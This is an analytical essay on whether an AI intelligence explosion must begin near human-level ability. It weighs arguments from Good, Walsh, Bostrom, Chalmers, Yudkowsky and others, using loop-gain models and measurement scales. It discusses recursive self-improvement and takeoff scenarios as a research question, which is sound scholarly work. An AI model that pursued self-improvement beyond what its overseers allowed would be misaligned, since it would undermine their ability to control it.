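# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Must Begin Near Human-Level Ability

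## Why a takeoff threshold near human ability looks like a coincidence

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Forecasts usually place its start near human-level ability, which critics find suspicious. They argue that the level of human ability is an accident of evolution, so it would be odd if the threshold for machines to set off an explosion lay just above it. This dispute is narrower than those over whether AI will ever match people and whether it would be dangerous if it did. Someone can expect superhuman machines within decades and still see no particular reason for an explosion, if one comes, to start near human ability.

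### Good's argument and the loop behind it

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

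Read literally, Good's condition lies well above the human level, since the machine must far surpass everyone at everything, but two considerations lower it. First, the argument depends only on skill at designing machines, so a machine might start the process while it still lagged at much else. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accordingly calls Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary. Second, Good thought that crossing the human range, the span from an ordinary adult to the best human at a task, would add little to a machine's cost. Good (1962) guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, and that a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". If so, a machine that reaches ordinary human ability has almost reached the top of the human range.

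The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's output raises the ability of the systems that do the next round of improvement. The word "self" is a little misleading, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both for an AI that rewrites its own files and for one that builds an entirely new successor, with people doing anything from almost all of the work to none of it. The term also includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense has already begun, because AI systems have found more efficient ways to multiply matrices and now help write the code of new AI systems, but that alone does not amount to an explosion.

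How much stronger depends on how much better a machine each machine can design, which Good's paragraph doesn't specify. Suppose that researchers improve an AI by one unit, that the improved AI contributes *g* further units, that those bring *g*² more, and so on. Call *g* the loop gain. The total improvement is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) for any *g* below one. A loop gain of 0.5 turns one unit into two, 0.9 turns it into ten, and 0.99 turns it into a hundred, and in each case the process then stops unless people contribute more. If the gain is above one, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

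The gain may change as AI improves. A program that can only tidy up code contributes very little to AI research, while one that can run a research programme may contribute a great deal. If the gain rises with capability and passes one at some level, that level is the takeoff threshold, above which AI's contribution to AI research makes progress accelerate.

A nuclear pile has this kind of threshold. Yudkowsky describes the first one, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues ran in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases other neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Adding uranium raises *k*. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so the team used neutron-absorbing rods to hold the reaction down while they added the last layer. They then drew one rod out six inches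 at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. During that climb, *k* was 1.0006.

The last foot of control rod was no different from the inches withdrawn before it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same example to illustrate a "threshold effect", in which a smooth change in the input produces an abrupt change in the result. Fermi could predict which layer would make the pile critical because he understood uranium. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research, as Yudkowsky points out, so nobody can calculate where its loop gain passes one. Still, the pile shows that such a threshold depends on the properties of the system. The critical layer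 depended on the uranium, the graphite and the shape of the pile, so if its height had exactly matched that of the physicists, the match would have needed an explanation.

Turing (1950) had applied the same picture to minds long before. He wrote that an idea put into most human minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, while a smallish proportion of minds are "supercritical" and may produce a whole theory. Animal minds, he thought, are clearly subcritical. This places the critical point inside the human range. But Turing was describing how ideas lead to more ideas, which is a different process from machines designing machines, and he said himself that these remarks were not convincing arguments.

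### The anthropocentric objection

The claim under attack has a well-known statement in a short article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Human-level artificial intelligence leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence", wrote Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, and he added that the period in which machines and humans are roughly matched will probably be brief. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who dates the article to 2002, quotes these lines as an example of what he thinks is wrong with the idea. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sets out six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, although he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Five of them are reasons why the loop might fail to run away at any level, for example because returns diminish or because speed alone does not make a mind cleverer. The remaining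 one, which he calls "anthropocentric", is about location. Written out as premises it runs:

1. Ability lies along a wide spectrum, which takes in cockroaches, mice and people and need not end with people.
2. The human place on that spectrum is an accident. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin put humans close to the apes, and Walsh expects AI to teach a similar lesson about human intelligence.
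3. Nothing links that place to a tipping point in the improvement of machines.
4. A tipping point just above human ability is therefore improbable.

Walsh's wording is slightly weaker than the fourth line. He writes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is a special tipping point. To conclude that this is "improbable", one needs a rule for assigning probabilities to the possible tipping points when nothing favours any of them. Walsh also asks which human level people mean, that of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. He allows that some other level of intelligence may be a tipping point, so this argument alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion that begins at another level.

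The argument depends mostly on its third premise. People have often been wrong to think themselves special, as Copernicus and Darwin showed, and this gives the premise some inductive support. But that record is weak evidence against a specific mechanism that would make human-level ability the threshold, if someone can identify one. The obvious candidate is that humans design the machines, but Walsh rejects this reply as circular.

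Walsh's objection does not fit Bostrom's article very well. Bostrom expects machines to pass quickly through the human level mainly because of Moore's law, the observed doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years. At one doubling every two years, machines that match human thinking speed would be more than a hundred times faster fourteen years later (seven doublings make a factor of 128). This requires no threshold, because the same steady growth that brought machines to the human level carries them past it. Bostrom treats the feedback loop separately, and there he allows for diminishing returns and sees no clear way to predict the outcome. Walsh's objection applies to a further claim, that progress changes character somewhere near the human level.

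In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report that proponents of an intelligence explosion often believe in a critical threshold around the human level. They list Walsh's objection, "Why should the human level be special?", but consider his arguments far from conclusive. In response to this objection, they cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. Bacteria evolve both their hardware and their software. Humans evolve their hardware but design some of their software, for instance by going to school. An artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as intelligent as humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, would have designed hardware and software, which might let it develop very quickly.

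This does not adequately answer Walsh. Tegmark distinguishes designed things from evolved ones, but a machine as intelligent as a mouse and a machine as intelligent as a physicist are both designed. His distinction is a reason to expect fast progress from machines in general, but it does not determine the level of ability at which that progress starts.

In another reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) gives an explosion better odds than Walsh does but agrees that the threshold's location is an open question. He admits that nobody knows the minimum intelligence that recursive self-improvement requires. He thinks one can argue for a level on a par with human intelligence, but he cannot rule out a lower one, and he adds that an AI might need to exceed human intelligence by some unknown amount.

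### How big the coincidence is

Suppose a takeoff threshold exists and is equally likely to fall in any of 20 orders of magnitude of computing power (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Then the probability that it falls in the one just above human ability is 1/20, or 5%.

The 20 is a round number chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured it. The definition of "near" matters as much. Bostrom quotes estimates of the human brain's processing power that span three orders of magnitude, from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). If a threshold anywhere in that range counts as near human, the probability rises to 15%. These calculations assume that a threshold exists, so someone who gives even odds to its existence should halve each figure. They also assume that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude of computing power,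 and spreading the chances evenly over a different scale could give a different probability.

Evidence could also raise the 5% probability. It corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so evidence that is 19 times as likely if the threshold sits just above human ability as if it sits elsewhere would make the two equally likely. A vague analogy is unlikely to provide evidence that strong, but a good mechanism could. The objection is best taken as a reason to require such a mechanism, since it cannot show that none exists.

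### Level and time

One apparent coincidence is in level, because the takeoff threshold supposedly sits close to human ability on a scale of capability. The other is in time, because people now alive supposedly live close to the date of a takeoff.

The coincidence in level can occur without the coincidence in time, and vice versa. If computers had arrived ten thousand years later, a threshold just above human ability would be just as odd, but nobody alive today would be anywhere near a takeoff. Now suppose instead that the threshold lies ten orders of magnitude of computing power above the human level, which is surely too far for its level to look suspicious. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows tenfold about every 6.6 years, and machines reach the threshold some 66 years after they match the brain's computing power. That is still very soon compared with five thousand years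 of written history. This assumes that the doubling continues, and Bostrom warns that Moore's law could stop holding at any point. A long enough stall would delay the takeoff so much that its timing would no longer be a coincidence.

Some prominent people now say that the takeoff is close or has already begun. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and Elon Musk as placing humanity at the "event horizon" of the singularity a few months earlier. Klainerman, a mathematician, disagrees. He grants that a system such as AlphaEvolve can propose changes to algorithms, including some that help to train its underlying language model, but he sees nothing close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Altman and Klainerman disagree about when the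 takeoff starts, and either could be right wherever the threshold lies relative to human ability.

There are six main answers to the suspicion of coincidence, and several of them address only one of its two forms.

- The threshold lies far above human ability, so machines will pass through the human range without setting off an explosion there.
- The threshold lies far below human ability, so systems much less capable than people could start the process.
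- The question is ill posed, because "human level" and "threshold" do not mark two points on a single scale, and there is then no distance between them to explain.
- An observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain someone to observe them, makes observers likely to find themselves near a takeoff, whatever the level at which it begins.
- There is no threshold, and AI's contribution to its own improvement grows without any level at which the process changes character.
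- People now alive really do live in an unusual era, and the nearness of a takeoff is one more unusual thing about it.

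## Conceptual analysis of whether the question is well posed

Calling a takeoff threshold suspiciously close to human ability makes sense only if both can be placed on a scale with meaningful distances. Several writers doubt that such a scale exists. If they are right, there is no coincidence to explain, and saying that the threshold is far above or far below human ability makes no sense either.

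### Order without distance

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which of them scratches which. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but by other tests diamond is several times as hard. The scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers record only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so we can change only the unit and the zero point.

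Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds and machines by intelligence, whether the takeoff threshold is near human level would depend on the scale used. If a mouse scores 1, a human 1,000 and the threshold 10,000, the threshold is about nine times as far from the human as the mouse is. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score gives 0, 3 and 4, which puts the threshold only a third as far from the human as the mouse is. The threshold is above human level on both scales because taking logarithms changes the distances between scores but not their order.

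Walsh raises this point himself as a mathematical quibble, remarking that on a logarithmic scale "exponential growth is merely linear". He then assumes that some appropriate and reasonable scale exists. But his own objection also depends on such a scale, because a ranking that only places humans somewhere between cockroaches and cleverer machines can't make a tipping point *just* above humans improbable.

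The difficulty arises in practice with chess ratings. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore roughly exponentially on the basic measure. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

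This weakens an argument that the philosopher David Thorstad makes against an intelligence explosion. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He infers that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. But the survey measured performance in the two games in Elo, so those linear gains are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The other three fields don't use Elo, but the argument still needs a reason to treat their customary metrics as the right scale for intelligence. Thorstad does fairly ask anyone who thinks that intelligence is proportional to hardware to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of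 transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion.

A natural scale of intelligence could avoid these problems. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes one that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed with Shane Legg. It scores every agent between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Because the scores are averages, the differences between them are meaningful, not just their order. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. Hutter does not know where humans fall on the scale. He doubts that they are close to the top but cannot rule it out. He also suggests that among very capable agents, even a tiny lead on the scale might decide which one survives.

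The choice of scale matters most when someone turns the coincidence into a probability. The earlier figure of 5% came from assuming that the threshold was equally likely to fall in any of 20 orders of magnitude of computing power. If that range runs from 1 to 10²⁰ in some unit, with human ability at 10¹⁰, then the stretch from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ is one of 20 equal parts on the logarithmic scale. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the raw amount of computing power, the same stretch covers only 9 × 10¹⁰ of the 10²⁰ units. Its probability is then about one in a billion, and that of the top order of magnitude is 90%. Changing the scale alone makes the coincidence some 50 million times less likely.

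The logarithmic version is easier to defend. If computing power grows by a steady factor each year, spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude also spreads it evenly over dates, while spreading it evenly over raw amounts puts nearly all of it at the very end of the period. But this defence depends on how computing power grows, and someone who cares about a different quantity need not accept it.

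Whether the threshold for an intelligence explosion falls within the human range is a well-posed question even on an ordinal scale. If the threshold lies above the median adult and below the best researcher, it does so on every scale that preserves the order. Switching between such scales changes only how wide the human range is compared with everything outside it, and therefore how surprising it would be to find the threshold there.

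### Whether acceleration depends on the scale

The takeoff threshold also depends on the scale used to measure ability, because it is defined in terms of accelerating progress. Suppose that ability doubles in each round of self-improvement, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The gains are 1, 2 and 4, each twice the last, so the loop gain is two. On a base-two logarithmic scale, the same ability levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each gain is then 1, so the loop gain is one and progress does not accelerate. Thorstad notes that "accelerating" is ambiguous even on a single scale, because exponential growth adds a larger amount each year while its percentage rate stays constant.

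Ord looks for conclusions about growth that hold when the measure changes. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, so they agree on whether growth goes to infinity by some finite date and whether it levels off at a finite value. Measures that are not similar can disagree. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes, its average time between failures can go to infinity at the moment its success rate reaches 100%, which is a finite value. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose ability *I* climbs steadily towards perfect play at *I* = 1. Measured by 1/(1 − *I*), its ability becomes infinite, but he doubts that any real explosion has taken place.

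Infinite growth is a poor practical test for a threshold, because real growth will almost certainly stop short of it. Comparing dates works better. If people alone would have taken ten years to build a certain system, and with AI's help they build it in one, progress has been ten times faster. This is true on every scale of ability, because changing the scale does not change when systems appear. A takeoff threshold can therefore be defined, independently of the scale, as the point where this speed-up begins to increase from one system to the next. Using this definition requires an estimate of how fast people would have progressed without AI.

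### Which humans, and at what

There is no agreement on which humans an AI must match to be at "human level". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scheme from Morris and colleagues (2023) whose levels of AI performance start from an "unskilled human". Other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require expert performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar for superintelligence at large organisations of humans. For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant comparison may be with the whole community of AI researchers, since they are the ones improving AI today. A single program that matched the median researcher would add one worker to thousands and hardly change the loop gain.

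*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison, not a proper definition, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and because human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. That conclusion seems hasty, because a sociological comparison can be exact once someone states the population, the task and the tools.

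*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes rating AI on levels defined by the share of all people who succeed at a task. It criticizes the common practice of comparing AI with whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in *B*⁵ succeeds at level 5, where *B* is a constant fitted to human test results. If *B* were ten, about one person in 100,000 would succeed at level 5. The scheme covers 18 separate dimensions of capability and knowledge. It gives the human range a definite bottom and top, which is enough to ask whether the threshold for an intelligence explosion lies inside that range. But the scale stops at the best human alive, so it cannot express how far above people a threshold might lie.

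AI ability needs to be described along separate dimensions because it is so uneven. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes AI competence as an irregular surface that varies with the model's size, the computing power it uses, and the complexity and wording of the task. A system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the objection that this unevenness makes AGI an incoherent threshold, and replies that "all tasks at human expert level" remains coherent however uneven the abilities are.

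The reply is correct but helps little with the takeoff question. A system's worst ability determines when it meets this definition, and by then it may have long surpassed experts at everything else. If the worst ability is folding laundry or judging wine, the feedback loop in AI research can start before the system acquires it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds it more useful to ask which parts of human competence AI systems replicate, scale up or bypass. For a takeoff, the relevant part is AI research, so the better marker is research parity, the point at which AI can do every task in AI research as well as human researchers can.

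Abilities can still be uneven at research parity, since a system might write better code than any engineer and still choose experiments badly. Tests can miss this gap because few benchmarks include the conflicting goals and partial information found in most research. *Pathways to AGI* observes that human intelligence often shows most clearly under those conditions.

### One mind or a whole system

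Speed complicates the assumption, made so far, that what crosses the threshold is a single mind with a level of ability. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the information it receives. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

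Walsh insists that thinking faster is different from being more intelligent. A faster-thinking dog, he says, is still unlikely to play chess. Speed may multiply what a mind can already do while adding little to what it can't. But a takeoff depends on how much research gets done per year, so a program with the ability of an average researcher and a hundred times the speed would be at human level in the problems it could solve and far above it in yearly output.

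Running more copies of an AI might also push total research effort past a threshold, without making any one copy more able. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For each AI instance that can run today, more instances could then run than there are people on earth.

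It is unclear how much running many copies of an AI would help. The physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to single out AI, because the world already has billions of humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections, answers that digital minds are fast, easy to copy and able to coordinate their goals. This answer has some force, because every copy could work on AI, while few humans do. But Hutter finds no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is. Although an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, he does not think it obvious that larger groups are cleverer at every scale.

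Including hardware makes the system larger still. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. These loops run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the program that wraps around a model in seconds, while better methods for the main phase of training take months to develop and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process would take decades. The software loop might take off long before the hardware loops could, or the loops might take off only in combination. In that case, the threshold would be a property of the whole system of models, people and factories, much as criticality was a property of Fermi's whole reactor pile.

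This weakens both sides' arguments. Forecasters cannot infer the start of a takeoff from the ability of a single mind. Walsh's spectrum from cockroach to human covers only single minds, so a threshold that belongs to a research system may not fall anywhere on it.

### Three ways to measure the distance

The question becomes answerable once someone specifies how to measure nearness to human-level ability. Training compute, calendar time and the share of research automated would all work, but each produces a different question.

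Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a system. Measured this way, the distance to the threshold is the ratio of the compute needed to start a takeoff to the compute needed to reach research parity. This stays close to Walsh's version of the coincidence in level and makes it precise enough for the kind of probability calculated above. The human reference point has to be the first AI at research parity, because estimates of the brain's processing power are in operations per second, not total training operations. The ratio also has to specify a date, because algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in roughly two years. Using effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, corrects for this.

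The distance between research parity and takeoff can be measured in calendar time. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product of 11.25 down to ten. Effective compute therefore grows by about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a threshold ten orders of magnitude above parity would arrive in ten years, compared with 66 years if computing power doubled every two years. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same gap would take about 15 years. All three factors are uncertain, and AI's own help with research before the threshold would shorten the time needed.

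Nearness on this measure reflects how fast current growth is and doesn't require human ability to be special, so only the coincidence in time still needs explaining.

The third measure is the automation share, the fraction of AI research work, weighted by importance, that AI does. On this measure the human level is no longer arbitrary, because research parity is the top of the scale, 100%, where no research task still needs people. Evolution may have set human ability by accident, but that ability matters to the process because human researchers do whatever work AI does not. The question is then why a takeoff would require a share near 100% when 50% or 20% might be enough. The answer depends largely on how much the remaining human work slows the rest. Thorstad gives the simplest case, in which nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the last tenth cannot, so the whole process runs at most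 ten times faster.

Measuring ability by the share of work AI does also has problems of scale. Shares of 90% and 99% look close, but people do ten times as much of the work at 90% as at 99%. Someone also has to choose how to weight tasks by importance. The scale ends at parity with humans, so anyone testing whether the threshold lies far above human ability has to use compute or time as well.

### Agreement between measures

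If several independent measures agreed on where the threshold lies, that would refute the view that the question is ill posed. Agreement between Elo and the odds of winning, for instance, would not count, because they are the same measure on different scales and will always pick out the same program. Training compute, the length of the tasks a system can complete and the share of research it automates could easily disagree.

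Suppose researchers had found the system at which the speed-up over human-only research began to climb. On each measure, they could then compare the gap between research parity and that system with the width of the human range. If the gap were small compared with the human range on every measure that can express it, and the automation share were close to 100%, "near human ability" would describe something about the world. If the gap were a tenth of the human range in task length but fifty times the human range in compute, the phrase would have no single meaning and the question would be ill posed.

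Some measures will be unsuitable for the comparison. The research organisation METR tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. Ord warns that this time horizon could become infinite while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, because an infinite horizon means only that the system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test.

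Before a takeoff, researchers can run only a weaker version of the test, which compares the gaps between existing systems. If the gap in effective compute between two successive models is about the same as the gap between the previous two, researchers can check whether the gaps in task length and automation share are also about the same. The more often they are, the less a claim that the threshold is near depends on the choice of scale.

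## Arguments from the ability of the designers

The most direct reply to the charge of coincidence is that people design the machines, so a machine must exceed human design ability before it can improve on its makers' work. On this view, a machine slightly better at design than people could build a better one, and the explosion would start just above the human level. The reply depends on the claim that the machine designs better than its makers and on the further claim that each improvement leads to another at least as large. The first claim does put a milestone near human ability, but it doesn't establish the second.

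### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the reply its most careful form. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
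2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each premise holds only without "defeaters", which are disasters, shortages or choices that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. Chalmers argues for the premise about AI by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and that people will probably learn to simulate a brain. The dispute over the threshold concerns the other two premises.

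The step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation also has a limit, because beyond some point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible to him. This step does not require AI to help improve itself, because human researchers could take machines through the human range with the same methods that brought them to it.

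The feedback loop comes in at the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers states it for any capacity that systems can have more or less of, such as programming ability. Let *G*(*x*) be how much of the capacity system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the most that *x* could give to a system of its own making. He requires that:

- *G*′(us) > *G*(us), so people can create a system with more of the capacity than they have themselves;
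- among the systems that follow, *G*′ grows at least in proportion to *G*, so a system with *k* times as much of the capacity as another can create one with at least *k* times as much as the other could.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that if people can build a system 10% better than themselves, that system can build one at least 10% better again, and 49 such generations add up to more than a hundredfold improvement. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the loop gain is one half, and the systems never get more than about 21% above the human level. Yampolskiy points out that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But that series takes 12,367 terms to pass ten, so a process that followed it would hardly be an explosion.

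Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example shows that better designers can make much better products, but Turing's computers were not themselves designers, so it leaves open whether the gains carry over to the next generation. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and regrets that none of the commentators focused on it.

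Proportionate gains in ability don't by themselves make progress faster in calendar time, so Chalmers relies on faster hardware for the speedup. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take 2, 1, ½, … calendar years, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, as he acknowledges, but ability could still increase greatly in a short time.

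### Crossover and loop gain

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by other people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion guide to the book, quotes this definition.

The crossover lies near human ability almost by definition, because it compares the machine's contribution with that of its makers. If evolution had made people twice as clever, the crossover would have been higher, because machines would have had more to match. Designers of any ability would find it near their own level, so the lesson from Copernicus and Darwin that humans are not special is no argument against a crossover near human ability. "Near" has to refer to total research output, though, not the ability of a single machine. *Superintelligence 6* criticizes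 Bostrom for not quantifying where the crossover lies, and calls it doubtful that a single project would easily grow large enough to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve.

The point where the loop gain passes one depends on the returns to research, meaning how much better AI becomes for a given increase in research effort, rather than on the ability of its makers. This point can be far from the crossover, where AI begins to supply more than half of all improvement. If the loop gain is *g*, each unit of improvement by people leads to a total of 1/(1 − *g*), including the original unit. AI's share of that total is *g*, so the crossover comes at a gain of 0.5. At a gain of 0.9, AI supplies nine-tenths of all improvement, but progress would still fade if people stopped contributing. In this simple model, which keeps the gain constant, a takeoff requires a crossover,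 but a crossover can easily happen without leading to a takeoff.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody of Good's argument that has the same gap. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all the activities of teaching. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink from one generation of pupils to the next. AI may well escape those limits, but because the two arguments have the same form, the case for that has to come from facts about AI design.

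### Is the argument circular?

Walsh considers the reply that humans are special because no other creature on Earth can design new intelligence. He objects that this reply "supposes its conclusion" by assuming that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an explosion. He adds that even a superhuman AI might not be enough to start one.

Walsh's charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers directly from "we design the machines" that "the explosion starts near our level". It is less fair to Chalmers. He lists "failure of takeoff", the possibility that humans are not at a point from which they can create systems more intelligent than themselves, among the obstacles to his conclusion, and gives separate reasons to doubt this obstacle. An argument that states and defends a doubtful premise isn't circular, though it may be weak. Walsh also grants half of what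 he accuses the argument of assuming. He expects people to build superhuman AI within decades, and if they do, then *G*′(us) is greater than *G*(us). His remaining point, that superhuman AI might not be enough, is a doubt about the loop gain.

Walsh supported this doubt in 2016 with what he considers one of his strongest arguments, that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Systems that learned to recognize speech did not improve the learning algorithm, and people find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. AlphaEvolve has since proposed changes that help to train its own underlying language model, so one system can now do tasks and also improve its own ability to some extent, but this modest contribution is still far from a loop gain of one.

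Yampolskiy instead defends the human level by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person with unlimited time and paper could compute by following a procedure, and vice versa. Yampolskiy infers that human-level intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. This doesn't address the charge of circularity, and it puts the threshold in the wrong place. Apart from their finite memory, ordinary computers have been universal for many decades, and for most of that time they did no AI research. Replying to a different critic, Chalmers notes that a single computational class can include mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein.

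### A threshold far above human ability

If the comparison with the makers doesn't determine the loop gain, the gain could still be well below one when machines reach the human level. Yampolskiy gives a reason to expect this. People have access to their own source code, their DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Similarly, the first human-level AI may be able to read all its own parameters but know no better than its makers which ones to change.

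The example of DNA is weaker than it looks because it concerns a species redesigning itself. AI researchers are building something else, and they have made a great deal of progress without understanding their own brains. Chalmers makes a related point against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who holds that designing a superhuman system would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers argues that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a quite different route from the one that led to human intelligence, so nobody has to understand the human mind first.

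People are also poor subjects for this kind of experiment, because a change to someone's DNA takes about twenty years to show its full effect on an adult mind, and nobody can rerun the same childhood with one gene altered. Yampolskiy himself points out that software, by contrast, can work without breaks, be copied and quickly edited, and use extra memory and processors. An AI no more able than a human researcher could therefore try out many changes on copies of itself and keep those that worked. Chalmers imagines a being so fast that it achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This probably overstates how much speed would help, because AI research depends on experiments as well as thought.

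Those who place the threshold far above us sometimes mean that improvement will stall soon after machines match people, because further gains are beyond anyone of merely human ability. For this to happen, people must be clever enough to build a machine as able as themselves, but not clever enough, even with that machine's help, to build a better one. Chalmers considers this possibility and finds it implausible. The earlier illustration gives a rough estimate of how unlikely it is. Suppose human ability is in the middle of the 20 orders of magnitude and people can build machines that at least reach it. If people's limit is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude above that, the probability that it falls in the first is 10%. Appealing to a stall therefore replaces Walsh's coincidence with another that is not much smaller.

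An intelligence explosion might begin near human-level ability if people run out of ways to improve machines just as the machines reach parity with them. But researchers who are still making progress towards parity evidently have some ideas left. In chess, designers kept finding improvements after their programs had overtaken every human player.

The far-above answer avoids this problem if it means only that the loop gain stays below one until AI reaches the threshold. Until then, people keep contributing, AI multiplies their contributions, and AI improves through the human range and beyond. This version seems much more defensible, and it's compatible with very fast progress. At a loop gain of 0.9, AI already multiplies the human contribution by ten, so it might not take long to reach a threshold far above human ability.

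### The least that could start an explosion

Yudkowsky tries to bound the threshold from both sides. For the upper bound, he imagines an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science in greater depth and breadth than any earlier designers of AI. If this "fast parallel von Neumann" can't build something better than itself, he reasons, then people can't either. So if an explosion is possible at all, such a system should be able to start one. True values rarely equal their bounds, so he guesses that the explosion would begin well before that point.

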